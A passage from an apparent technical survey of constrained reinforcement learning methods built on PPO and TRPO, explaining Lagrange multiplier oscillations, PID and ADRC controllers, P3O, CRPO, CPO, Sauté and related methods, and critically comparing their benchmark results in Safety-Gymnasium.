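Each update adds the current excess to λ, so λ depends on the sum of all past excesses rather than the current cost. λ keeps rising until the cost drops below the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast, so λ is at its highest when the cost reaches the limit. The agent then becomes overcautious and gives up reward, λ slowly declines, and the cost eventually climbs past the limit again.

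Stooke and colleagues recorded cycles like this in Safety Gym, where λ lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They saw oscillations or overshoot that settled slowly in most of its environments.

A simplified version of their analysis shows where the cycles come from. Let e be the excess cost, and let λ₀ be the weight at which cost would hold steady. Suppose that cost falls at a rate proportional to how far λ is above λ₀, while λ grows in proportion to e:

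e′ = −k(λ − λ₀) and λ′ = ηe, which together give e″ = −kηe

This is the equation of a mass on a frictionless spring, and its solutions oscillate forever. The full equations, which Stooke and colleagues take from Platt and Barr (1988), contain some damping, so real oscillations can die out. A larger η makes the cycles shorter and the cost overshoot smaller.

In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, raising η eventually eliminated the cost oscillations. But cost estimates are noisy, and when η was very high, λ jumped between extremes from one iteration to the next, which lowered the return. Convergence proofs for the method don't justify a high η either, because they assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. This slow change allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

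How cost is measured can add to the delay. OmniSafe averages the last 50 recorded episode costs. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and a batch contains 20,000, this average covers two and a half batches, so it includes episodes from earlier policies.

### The PID controller

Engineers have long dealt with this kind of lag in thermostats and motors. A controller that responds to the accumulated error is an integral controller. Engineers often add a term for the current error (proportional) and one for its rate of change (derivative), which makes it a PID controller. Achiam (2021) recounts in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the limits of CPO in Safety Gym led him and his colleagues to work on the multiplier instead.

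At each iteration, their controller computes:

- the excess, Δ = C − d
- the accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ)
- the latest rise in cost, R = max(0, C − C_previous)
- the multiplier, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D R)

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is essentially the ordinary Lagrangian update, with K_I as the learning rate. The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers λ as soon as the cost falls below it. In the spring equation, this adds a term −kK_P e′, which acts as friction. The derivative term raises λ when the cost is increasing, even below the limit, but does not lower λ when the cost is falling. The integral term is necessary because without it λ would drop to zero whenever the cost reached the limit, and the cost would rise again.

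The next table compares three controllers on the same invented series of costs, with d = 25, K_I = K_P = 0.01 and K_D = 0.02. The cost was 65 before the series began, and I starts at zero.

| Cost | Integral only | Integral and proportional | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 55 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
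| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With only the integral term, λ is 0.70 both when the cost is 55 and when it is 10. Adding the proportional term changes these values to 1.00 and 0.55. The derivative term changes λ in the last two rows, raising it from 0.30 to 0.50 while the cost is still below the limit. In real training, the controllers would also change the costs.

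Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on a version of PPO with a recurrent network. On Doggo's easier Button task, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200. They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude on four tasks and measured the total excess cost over training. A proportional term reduced this total on every task as long as K_I was below 0.1. On Doggo's harder goal task, it also achieved combinations of high return and low excess cost that no setting of the ordinary update had reached. In another test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

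Their returns on Doggo were far higher than in Safety Gym's original experiments, where PPO-Lagrangian got no return with this robot, but their cost limits were also two to eight times Safety Gym's limit of 25. The recurrent network may have helped too. The fair comparison is with the ordinary Lagrangian update in the same paper, which used the same network and limits.

To make training less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, they also rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient before combining the two. On Point's goal task, training was then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without this step, the three runs differed greatly.

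OmniSafe's version smooths the proportional and derivative terms to reduce noise, which reintroduces some delay. It also measures the rise in cost over several updates and can cap λ. Its documentation gives a formula that adds all three terms to the previous λ, but the code computes λ from those terms alone. The documented formula would accumulate the proportional term over time, making it another integral term, so reimplementations should follow the code.

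### Does PID control help elsewhere?

Other groups have had mixed results with PID control. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, based on five seeds and ten million steps on each of four tasks, reports that PPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillated strongly and that the PID version markedly reduced the largest violations. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, both with TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a car-like robot, both earned a return of 2.91. PID control had the lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but in the worst 1% of episodes its cost was at least 83, against 64 for the ordinary multiplier.

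Spoor and colleagues compared the two kinds of update on PPO at more than one cost limit. The table shows return and then cost for their four navigation tasks, averaged over ten seeds:

| Task | Ordinary, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Ordinary, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
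| Button | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

At a limit of 10, the ordinary update kept the average cost within the limit on all four tasks, while PID control did so on only one. At a limit of 25, PID control succeeded on three tasks and the ordinary update on one, though the ordinary update exceeded the limit by less than 2 on each of the other three. Someone who tested only one limit would have picked a different clear winner depending on the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither update is consistently best and recommend testing several limits per task.

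That advice is sound, but the experiment is a weak test of PID control. It used a K_P and K_I of 0.0001 and a K_D of zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 or 1. At 0.0001, a cost 50 above the limit changes the proportional term by only 0.005, which is too little for any real damping when useful weights lie between about 0.1 and 10. The integral term also builds up slowly, which may be why PID control still had a cost of 27.5 on the Goal task with a limit of 10. The results are better evidence that PID control is sensitive to its settings than of what a well-tuned controller can do.

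### ADRC: a moving target and an observer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to reduce this sensitivity with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another technique from engineering. They change two things. The first is the target. At the start of training, an agent's cost may be far above the limit, and demanding an immediate correction makes λ jump. Their controller instead follows a target that starts at the current cost and declines smoothly to d:

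target(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

This is the case where the cost is steady at first. C₀ is the initial cost, and c sets how fast the target falls. With C₀ = 85, d = 25 and c = 0.1, the target is 69 at t = 10, 37 at t = 30 and 27 at t = 50. The controller therefore allows violations early on, which is meant to avoid larger swings later.

The second change is an observer, a calculation that estimates how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than λ, such as noise and the agent's progress at earning reward. The controller adjusts λ to cancel this estimated disturbance. A setting ω determines how fast the observer adapts, and the program calculates a minimum safe value for ω from the costs seen so far.

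When Zhang and colleagues substitute the observer into the controller, they get proportional, integral and derivative terms, all measured from the moving target, plus a correction for the target's acceleration. With a constant target, this is PID control with the three gains linked through ω. The method therefore adds a moving target and a rule for choosing the gains to an existing way of responding to cost.

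They compared the controllers on PPO with five seeds. These are averages over training, where the violation rate is the share of training spent above the limit:

| Task | Controller | Violation rate | Average excess | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush | Ordinary | 68% | 21.5 | 43.4 |
| CarPush | PID | 62% | 12.4 | 33.7 |
| CarPush | ADRC | 42% | 11.7 | 29.2 |
| RacecarGoal | Ordinary | 81% | 31.2 | 54.2 |
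| RacecarGoal | PID | 72% | 27.1 | 49.0 |
| RacecarGoal | ADRC | 47% | 12.3 | 30.1 |

ADRC had the lowest figures throughout, but the agents still spent more than 40% of training above the limit. The paper reports reductions of up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in excess and 67% in cost, but these are the best cases across its experiments. For PPO on these two tasks, the violation rate fell by about 40% relative to the ordinary update. The spread between seeds was at least 15 percentage points for every controller on RacecarGoal, and the small gap in excess between PID and ADRC on CarPush could easily be due to chance.

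An ablation on RacecarGoal suggests that both changes matter. The violation rate was 33% for the full method, 65% without the moving target, 54% without the observer setting, and 79% for PID control. But the full method's rate on the same task was 47% in the main comparison, so differences of 10 or 15 points mean little.

The claim of robustness needs qualifying too. Changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues call this robust because 70% is still below PID control's 79%, but a user who picked the wrong gain would lose most of the improvement over PID control.

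### PPO-EAL: a quadratic penalty

A different remedy is to change the policy's objective as well as the update of λ. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the square of the excess:

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d) − (β/2) max(0, C(π) − d)²

When the cost is above the limit, the gradient of this objective weights cost by λ + β(C(π) − d). With λ = 0.5, β = 0.01 and an excess of 40, the weight is 0.9, and it returns to 0.5 as soon as the excess is gone. The quadratic term therefore responds immediately, much like proportional control, and Stooke and colleagues had noted that the two damp oscillations similarly. Under certain conditions, solutions of the new problem match those of the constrained one with a finite β, whereas a quadratic penalty without λ would need an infinitely large β.

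The algorithm departs from this theory in two ways. Ding and colleagues set β equal to the learning rate of λ, although the theorem requires β to be sufficiently large, and they describe the result as approximately exact. Their policy update also squares the clipped cost surrogate instead of the excess. The surrogate estimates how much the current update will raise cost, so the squared term mainly discourages updates that raise cost, whether or not the agent is above the limit.

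In a second version, PPO-EAL-m, they add a multiple of the latest change in cost to each update of λ. They call this momentum and describe it as derivative-type damping. But λ accumulates these changes, which add up to a multiple of the current cost, so the rule is almost the same as the proportional-integral controller of Stooke and colleagues.

Both versions were tested on four simulated robots with thresholds for speed, position or torque. In these tests, the cost limit is the largest share of steps on which a robot may exceed its threshold, for example 1%.

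| Task | PPO reward | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-EAL-m reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 596.4 | 597.4 | 597.7 |
| Balancing a double pendulum | 577.3 | 575.3 | 577.3 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 18.5 | 18.7 | 33.7 |
| Walking on four legs | 27.2 | 27.1 | 27.6 |

Unconstrained PPO broke at least one limit on every task. PPO-EAL-m met every limit, and PPO-Lagrangian did too except on the double pendulum, where it went slightly over. On three tasks, PPO-EAL-m's reward was at most 2% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. It was much higher on the arm task, but three other constrained methods also had rewards of 33 or more there, so the gap reflects PPO-Lagrangian's poor result at least as much as any special strength of PPO-EAL.

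Experiments on the four-legged robot also show where the method becomes unreliable. Over five seeds, several runs without momentum exceeded the torque limit, while the average of the runs with momentum met every limit. Multiplying β by up to 20 caused no violations, but larger factors did. Ding and colleagues suggest that a very strong quadratic term outweighs the reward gradient and amplifies noise. Stooke and colleagues found the same trade-off when they made λ respond too fast.

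## Other ways to constrain PPO

PPO-Lagrangian changes only the advantages PPO trains on. Other methods add a different penalty to the objective, choose between reward and cost updates, modify the environment, or restrict each update directly. Some have no Lagrange multiplier and so avoid its delays.

### P3O: a penalty that starts at the limit

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced P3O, which adds one term to PPO's objective. It maximises:

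clipped reward objective − κ max(0, V)

V = average of max(r A_C, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_C) + (1 − γ)(C(π_old) − d)

A_C is the cost advantage, κ is a penalty weight and C is the discounted cost. V estimates how far the new policy's cost will exceed the limit. Its first part is the predicted change in cost from the update, and its second part is the old policy's excess over the limit, scaled to match the first.

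P3O uses the larger of the clipped and unclipped terms for cost, whereas PPO uses the smaller for reward. Suppose an action has a cost advantage of +3. If its ratio has dropped to 0.5, the clipped term (2.4) is larger than the unclipped one (1.5), and the sample has no gradient because the action is already much rarer. If the ratio has risen to 1.5, the unclipped term (4.5) is larger, and its gradient pushes the ratio back down.

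While V is negative, the penalty is zero and the objective is the same as PPO's. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 and a current cost of 20, the second part of V is −0.05, so the penalty starts once the first part exceeds 0.05. P3O can therefore penalize an update that would break the limit, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit.

The hypothetical robot from earlier shows why a fixed κ can work where a fixed penalty on all cost fails. Its best allowed policy drives straight through the hazards in 30% of episodes and takes the detour in the rest, for an average cost of exactly 25, the limit. Driving straight more often gains 4 units of return for every 50 units of cost, which isn't worthwhile if κ is above 0.08. Driving straight less often loses return without reducing the penalty, which is already zero. The best allowed policy is therefore optimal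 for every κ above 0.08. This would not hold for a penalty of (β/2) times the squared excess, because that penalty is almost flat just above the limit. With β = 0.01, the robot would settle at an average cost of 33.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove in general that, for each update, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the constrained problem's largest Lagrange multiplier. Nobody knows that multiplier in advance, and making κ very large increases the possible error in the update. This is because P3O estimates V from states the old policy visited, and the worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to κ and to the square root of the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The theorem covers the exact problem, not this estimate.

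They offer two ways to set κ. One raises it gradually during an update, up to a maximum, and stops the update when the KL divergence leaves a chosen range. The other standardises the advantages, and they found that one fixed κ then worked across tasks. When the cost advantages are standardised, the excess must be converted too. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), which used this version to train a walking robot, replaces the second part of V with ((1 − γ)(C(π_old) − d) + μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the original cost advantages.

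When V is positive, P3O's κ gives the cost gradient the same weight whether the agent is slightly or far above the limit. Below the limit, P3O does not discourage the agent from using its whole remaining allowance in one update. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) discourages this by starting the penalty when an update would use more than a fraction w of the allowance. With a limit of 25, a current cost of 15 and w = 0.5, the penalty starts at a predicted cost of 20. Above the limit, the objective is the same as P3O's.

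### CSPO: a correction scaled by the cost gradient

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the Lagrange multiplier but add a correction that acts immediately. Let g be the predicted excess cost and ∇g its gradient with respect to the policy network's weights. CSPO weights the cost gradient by:

λ + α max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²

Dividing by the squared length of the gradient makes the correction smaller when cost is more sensitive to changes in the network. Suppose the excess is 20 and α = 0.3. If the gradient has length 10, the extra weight is 0.06, and multiplying it by the gradient gives a correction of length 0.6. If the gradient has length 2, the extra weight is 1.5 and the correction has length 3. To a first approximation, either correction would remove 6 units of cost, or 30% of the excess. A fixed extra weight would produce a larger correction where cost is more sensitive, and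 could overshoot.

The program clips the reward and cost terms as P3O does and stops an update early if the measured KL divergence gets too large. With α = 0, the method is a version of PPO-Lagrangian. With α above 0 but without the division by ‖∇g‖², it adds a quadratic penalty much like PPO-EAL's. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the correction leaves the constrained problem's first-order optimality conditions unchanged, because it is zero for policies within the limit.

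In tests on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25, CSPO's average cost was within the limit on every task. On the four navigation tasks, it also had the highest return of any method that met the limit, though some of the margins were small. On the Point robot's goal task, for example, CSPO earned 23.8 and the next-best method within the limit earned 23.1. On HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 2,008, while FOCOPS earned 2,871 and also met the limit. CSPO used different values of α for running and navigation tasks (0.85 and 0.3), so α may need tuning for a new kind of task.

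### CRPO: a reward step or a cost step

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, avoid weighting reward against cost altogether. After each batch, their algorithm estimates the policy's cost and then makes one of two updates:

- if C(π) ≤ d + η, update the policy to increase reward
- otherwise, update the policy to reduce cost

Here η is a small tolerance. If the agent exceeds more than one cost limit, the algorithm picks any one of those costs to reduce. Each update can be an ordinary PPO update, using the reward advantage in the first case and the negative of the cost advantage in the second. A shortcut with a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +3 therefore has an advantage of either +2 or −3.

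CRPO avoids the lag of a multiplier, which can stay high after the cost has fallen. It returns to reward updates as soon as the cost is within the tolerance.

Xu and colleagues prove that, after T updates, the shortfall in return and the excess cost are both at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many updates. For the Lagrangian method they use as a comparison, the bound on excess cost shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

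The proof uses natural policy gradient, a method closely related to TRPO. Xu and colleagues extend the proof to TRPO but not to PPO, so a PPO version of CRPO, though easy to build, lacks the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to a policy chosen at random from those that passed the cost check during training, while experimenters usually evaluate the last policy.

The main objection to CRPO is that each update ignores either reward or cost. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that when violations are frequent or hard to eliminate, CRPO uses almost all its updates to reduce cost and performs the task poorly. An agent near the cost limit can also alternate between updates that undo each other.

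### CCPO: an update that improves both

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, look for a direction that improves reward and safety in the same update. Their method, CCPO, also replaces expected cost with a learned estimate of risk:

F(s) = u(s) + γ(1 − u(s)) × expected F(next state)

u(s) measures how unsafe the current state is, from 0 for a safe state to almost 1 for a very unsafe one. If u were exactly 1 in every unsafe state, the risk of a predictable path would be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a collision 50 steps ahead gives a risk of 0.61, and one 200 steps ahead gives 0.13. F can therefore warn the agent about a state that is safe now but leads to a collision.

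CCPO computes one gradient that increases return and another that reduces risk. If they point more than 90 degrees apart, adding them may make one goal worse, so CCPO first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Suppose a network has two weights, a return gradient of (1, 0) and a risk-reducing gradient of (−1, 1). Their sum, (0, 1), makes no progress on return. After the projections, the gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). CCPO then combines them, giving more weight to the one whose original gradient was shorter. The resulting update, about (0.29, 0.71), both increases return and reduces risk.

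Hao and colleagues prove that such an update increases return and reduces risk if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. How strongly the gradients conflict affects the size of the improvement but not the permitted step size. When the gradients are almost opposite, the projections are close to zero and CCPO follows the risk gradient alone. In practice, the gradients are noisy estimates and CCPO uses PPO-style clipping to stabilise repeated updates, so the theorem does not guarantee improvement at every training step.

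In a simulated braking task, CCPO stopped safely from all 15 starting states, with an average cost of control 1.05% above the optimum. CPO was also safe, but its average was 39.44% above the optimum. On four Safety-Gymnasium goal tasks with five seeds, CCPO's violation rates were between 0.3% and 4.9%. On Point's goal task, it had a violation rate of 4.9% and a return of 23.7, compared with 46.5% and 19.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. The methods' different aims probably explain part of the gap in violations, since a method that holds average cost near a limit can leave many individual episodes above it. On Racecar, the hardest robot to steer, CCPO had a lower return than CPO (13.9 compared with 17.7) but far fewer violations.

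### Sauté: the remaining budget as part of the state

A standard policy's input doesn't include the cost already incurred in an episode. Two robots with the same sensor readings choose actions in the same way, even if one has spent 24 steps in hazards, out of an allowance of 25, and the other has spent none.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, fix this by changing the environment and leaving the learning algorithm alone. Their wrapper adds one number to the state, the fraction of the cost budget that remains:

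z₀ = 1, and zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − costₜ/d) / γ_c

γ_c is a discount factor for cost, which they set to 1 in their experiments. With d = 25, a robot that has incurred a cost of 10 has z = 0.6. The wrapper also changes the reward:

- if z ≥ 0, the agent receives its usual reward
- if z < 0, the agent receives a penalty of −n instead

PPO then trains on this environment as it would on any other. Because the budget is part of the state, one policy can also learn to handle many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained agents with random budgets between 5 and 100 and could then choose the budget at test time by changing only its starting value.

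The wrapper's constraint is stricter than a CMDP's because the budget applies to every episode, so nine episodes without cost can't compensate for a tenth with a cost of 200. Sootla and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy that avoids the penalty also stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice, the penalty n has to be finite, and PPO may not find the optimal policy. The wrapper also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

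On a double-pendulum task, removing the penalty made the agent behave like an unconstrained one. Removing the budget from the state made it overcautious, because it couldn't observe how much of the budget remained. Increasing n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high cost, but values of 10,000 and above produced more of them, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

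On a simpler pendulum task, they added the wrapper to PPO, TRPO and SAC, and all three kept every test episode within the budget, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO did not. Sauté PPO lost more performance relative to its Lagrangian counterpart than Sauté TRPO did, so they used TRPO for the harder tasks. One of these is Car Goal, a modified Safety Gym task with a fixed unsafe region near the goal. Its episodes end once the robot reaches the goal. The 90% quantile in the table is the cost that 90% of episodes did not exceed.

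| Method | Return | Average cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TRPO | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| TRPO with PID control | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| TRPO limiting the worst 1% | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Sootla and colleagues set the budget to plain TRPO's average cost, about 20. Every method in the table is therefore safe by average cost, including plain TRPO, which ignores safety. The quantiles show that plain TRPO, CPO and both multiplier methods had a cost of around 50 or more in roughly 10% of episodes. Sauté had zero cost in at least 99% of episodes, and its return was only 5% below plain TRPO's.

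If at most 1% of episodes had any cost and the average over all episodes was 0.22, the episodes with a cost averaged at least 22, which is over the budget. This trained agent is therefore not "almost surely safe", a description that applies to the theoretical optimum.

The comparison also favours Sauté in two ways. The limit equals the unconstrained agent's average cost, so CPO and the Lagrangian methods can meet it with little change in behaviour. Sootla and colleagues also searched for good settings for Sauté on this task but used default settings for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. The results are good evidence that an average can hide dangerous episodes, but weaker evidence about how these methods would compare under a strict limit.

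### CPO: a cost limit inside the trust region

CPO restricts the update itself. Achiam and colleagues start from TRPO and add a condition on predicted cost:

maximise the average of A(s, a) under the new policy, subject to

C(π_old) + (average of A_C under the new policy) / (1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL ≤ δ

The first condition uses states visited by the old policy to predict the new policy's cost. The prediction can be wrong because the new policy visits different states, but Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

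C(π_new) ≤ predicted cost + 2γε / (1 − γ)² × average total variation distance

ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. Total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the KL limit keeps its average below √(δ/2). Combining this with the condition on predicted cost gives CPO's guarantee, the bound of d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)² given earlier.

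This guarantee allows some violation. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that adds the possible error to the predicted cost and keeps the total below the limit d. This update would always satisfy the limit, but its steps are very small. With γ = 0.99, the added term is about 14,000 × ε × √KL. If ε is 0.01 and the predicted cost is 5 below the limit, the KL divergence can be at most 0.0013, about an eighth of the usual 0.01. CPO uses the weaker guarantee because it allows larger steps.

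### Why clipping cannot replace the KL limit

PPO's clipping does not provide the same guarantee. As explained earlier, it neither keeps every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 nor limits the KL divergence, so PPO has no value of δ to put into CPO's bound before an update. Keeping every ratio in that range would be enough. The average of |r − 1| is twice the total variation distance, so that distance would be at most 0.1, not much more than the 0.07 that follows from a KL limit of 0.01.

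P3O and CSPO both have versions that stop an update when the measured KL divergence is too large. This limits how far the policy moves, but the check uses a sample and may detect an excessive divergence only after the step that caused it. The bound also requires each update to satisfy CPO's condition on predicted cost, which neither method enforces.

CPO's guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory because CPO computes each update using approximations like TRPO's and estimates from a limited batch. The resulting errors matter most when reward and cost conflict, because the best update then usually has a predicted cost exactly at the limit, d. Even if the errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, about half of these updates would exceed the limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues similarly criticize CPO for learning policies that only nearly satisfy the constraints.

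### SB-TRPO: a fraction of the possible cost reduction

If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO switches to a recovery step that reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues show how this can trap an agent when the limit is zero. Suppose a corridor leads to a reward but contains a hazard that the agent could learn to avoid. Entering the corridor less often reduces cost, and in their example, CPO's updates can never make the agent more likely to enter. The agent ends up with no violations but misses reward it could have earned safely.

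Their method, SB-TRPO, asks for only part of the possible reduction in cost. Let c* be the lowest cost available in the trust region. Each update must:

maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ C(π_old) − β(C(π_old) − c*) and average KL ≤ δ

If the current cost is 40, c* is 32 and β = 0.75, the update has to reduce cost by at least 6 and can increase reward within that constraint. With β = 1, it has to reduce cost by the full 8, as in CPO's recovery step.

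In practice, the program computes TRPO's best step for reward and its best step for cost, then mixes them. If the reward step would raise cost by 4 and the cost step would lower it by 8, a mixture of 17% reward step and 83% cost step lowers cost by about 6.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that exact updates converge to the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, to the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version has only a local guarantee, which covers reward as well as cost when the two goals do not conflict too strongly.

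The SB-TRPO experiments used seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks and set a cost limit of zero for every rival method. On the harder goal task for the Point robot, SB-TRPO had a return of 2.4 and no cost in 68% of episodes. CPO was safer, with no cost in 86% of episodes, but its return was −1.5. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 2.8 and no cost in 47% of episodes. SB-TRPO offers a useful compromise here, but it is still far from meeting a zero-cost limit, which it violates in about a third of episodes. A limit of zero is also especially awkward for Lagrangian methods, because cost is never negative, so λ can never fall.

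### FOCOPS and CUP: first-order alternatives

FOCOPS and CUP aim for constrained updates like CPO's using only ordinary gradient steps. In the FOCOPS paper, Zhang and colleagues first ignore the neural network and find the best update among all possible policies. When the current policy meets the limit, the answer has a simple form:

π*(a|s) is proportional to π_old(a|s) × exp((A − νA_C) / τ)

ν weights cost against reward, and τ determines how far the policy can move. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut or a detour with equal probability. The shortcut has a reward advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +3, and the detour has −1 and −3. With τ = 1 and ν = 0, the best update raises the shortcut's probability to 88%. With ν = 0.5, it lowers it to 27%. With ν = 0.5 and τ = 5, the change is much smaller, to 45%.

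The second step trains the network to match π* by minimising the KL divergence between them. Expanding that divergence shows that this is the same as maximising:

average of r(A − νA_C) − τ × KL(π_θ, π_old)

FOCOPS starts from CPO's problem and, without CPO's matrix calculations, derives an objective close to that of the KL-penalty version of PPO, using the kind of combined advantage found in PPO-Lagrangian. Its approximate bound on the worst constraint violation is derived for the ideal policy π*, which the network may not match exactly.

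*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) presents CUP, which deals with reward and cost in separate steps. It first improves the policy on reward alone, for example with a PPO update, to get an intermediate policy π_half. It then looks for a nearby policy with lower cost by minimising:

average of KL(π_half, π_θ) + ν × k × r A_C, with k = (1 − γλ) / (1 − γ)

Here λ is the generalised advantage estimation parameter, not the multiplier. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, k is about 6. If ν = 0, the second step leaves π_half unchanged. *CUP* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, argues that its bounds on return and cost are tighter than those behind CPO and FOCOPS.

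Belouadah and colleagues object that projections like those in FOCOPS and CUP mainly enforce the limit and do not preserve the solution of the original constrained problem. Both methods also have to learn a multiplier, ν, so they still face the difficulty of setting one.

### The methods compared

A constraint is inactive here when cost is within the limit, any multiplier has dropped to zero, and the update would not push cost over the limit.

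| Method | Part of PPO changed | Guarantee claimed | Becomes PPO when the constraint is inactive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Objective | Same solutions as each constrained update, if κ is large enough | Yes |
| CSPO | Objective | Same first-order optimality conditions as the constrained problem | Yes |
| CRPO | Choice of update | Errors in return and cost shrink as 1/√T, with natural policy gradient | Yes, if it uses PPO updates |
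| CCPO | Direction of update | Conflicting updates improve return and risk, with exact gradients and small steps | Yes, once the risk gradient is zero |
| Sauté | Environment | Optimal policy stays within budget in every episode, with an infinite penalty | Yes, apart from one extra input |
| CPO | Trust region replaces clipping | Cost exceeds d by at most a known bound, with exact updates | No, it becomes TRPO |
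| SB-TRPO | Trust region replaces clipping | Lowest cost, then highest reward at that cost, in finite problems with exact updates and β < 1 | No, it becomes TRPO |
| FOCOPS | KL penalty towards an ideal policy | Approximate bound on the worst violation | No, it resembles PPO's KL-penalty version |
| CUP | Extra projection after the update | Bounds on worst-case return and cost | Yes, if its first step is a PPO update |

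## What constrained methods gain and lose against PPO

Constrained methods usually incur much less cost than PPO, but the reward they give up ranges from almost none to almost all. Part of this loss comes from the cost limit itself, and part from the agent failing to find a good policy within it. Comparing several constrained methods on one task helps separate the two. If one method earns far more reward than another within the same limit, the limit can't explain the difference.

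### Reward lost to a speed limit

Ji and colleagues compared PPO with eight constrained methods in Safety-Gymnasium. On the six running and swimming tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45%, though Safety-Gymnasium's speed threshold, half of PPO's top speed, made a large loss likely for any algorithm. The scores of the other methods suggest how much of the loss comes from the threshold. The table gives the share of PPO's reward that each agent kept:

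| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | Best method within the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.55 (FOCOPS, CUP) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.44 | 0.48 (PID control) |
| Hopper | 0.58 | 0.73 (PID control, CPO, CUP) |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.73 (PID control) |
| Swimmer | 0.57 | 0.91 (PID control) |
| Walker2d | 0.44 | 0.51 (TRPO-Lagrangian) |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Other methods avoided about 10 of the 45 percentage points that PPO-Lagrangian lost. No method avoided the remaining 35, so the speed threshold probably accounts for most of them. This is an inference from the scores, not a finding of the paper. A better algorithm might recover some of those points.

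The results for Ant support this reading. Seven of the eight constrained methods kept between 51% and 55% of PPO's reward, although they handle cost in very different ways. We would expect this if the threshold limited reward and most methods reached that limit. On Swimmer, by contrast, PID control kept 91% of PPO's reward, so most of PPO-Lagrangian's loss was avoidable. PPO exceeded Swimmer's threshold on only 171 of 1,000 steps, compared with at least 543 for the other robots, so meeting the threshold required giving up less reward.

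The cost limit matters much less in these tasks than the speed threshold. A robot that runs at the threshold and uses its allowance of 25 steps to run at twice that speed travels only 2.5% further in the episode than one that stays at the threshold. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces an agent that trains with random allowances between 0 and 30, so that users can choose one after training. The choice made little difference to return on most of the speed-limited tasks. On Ant and Walker2d, this agent outperformed the other methods while incurring almost no cost.

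### Reward lost in navigation

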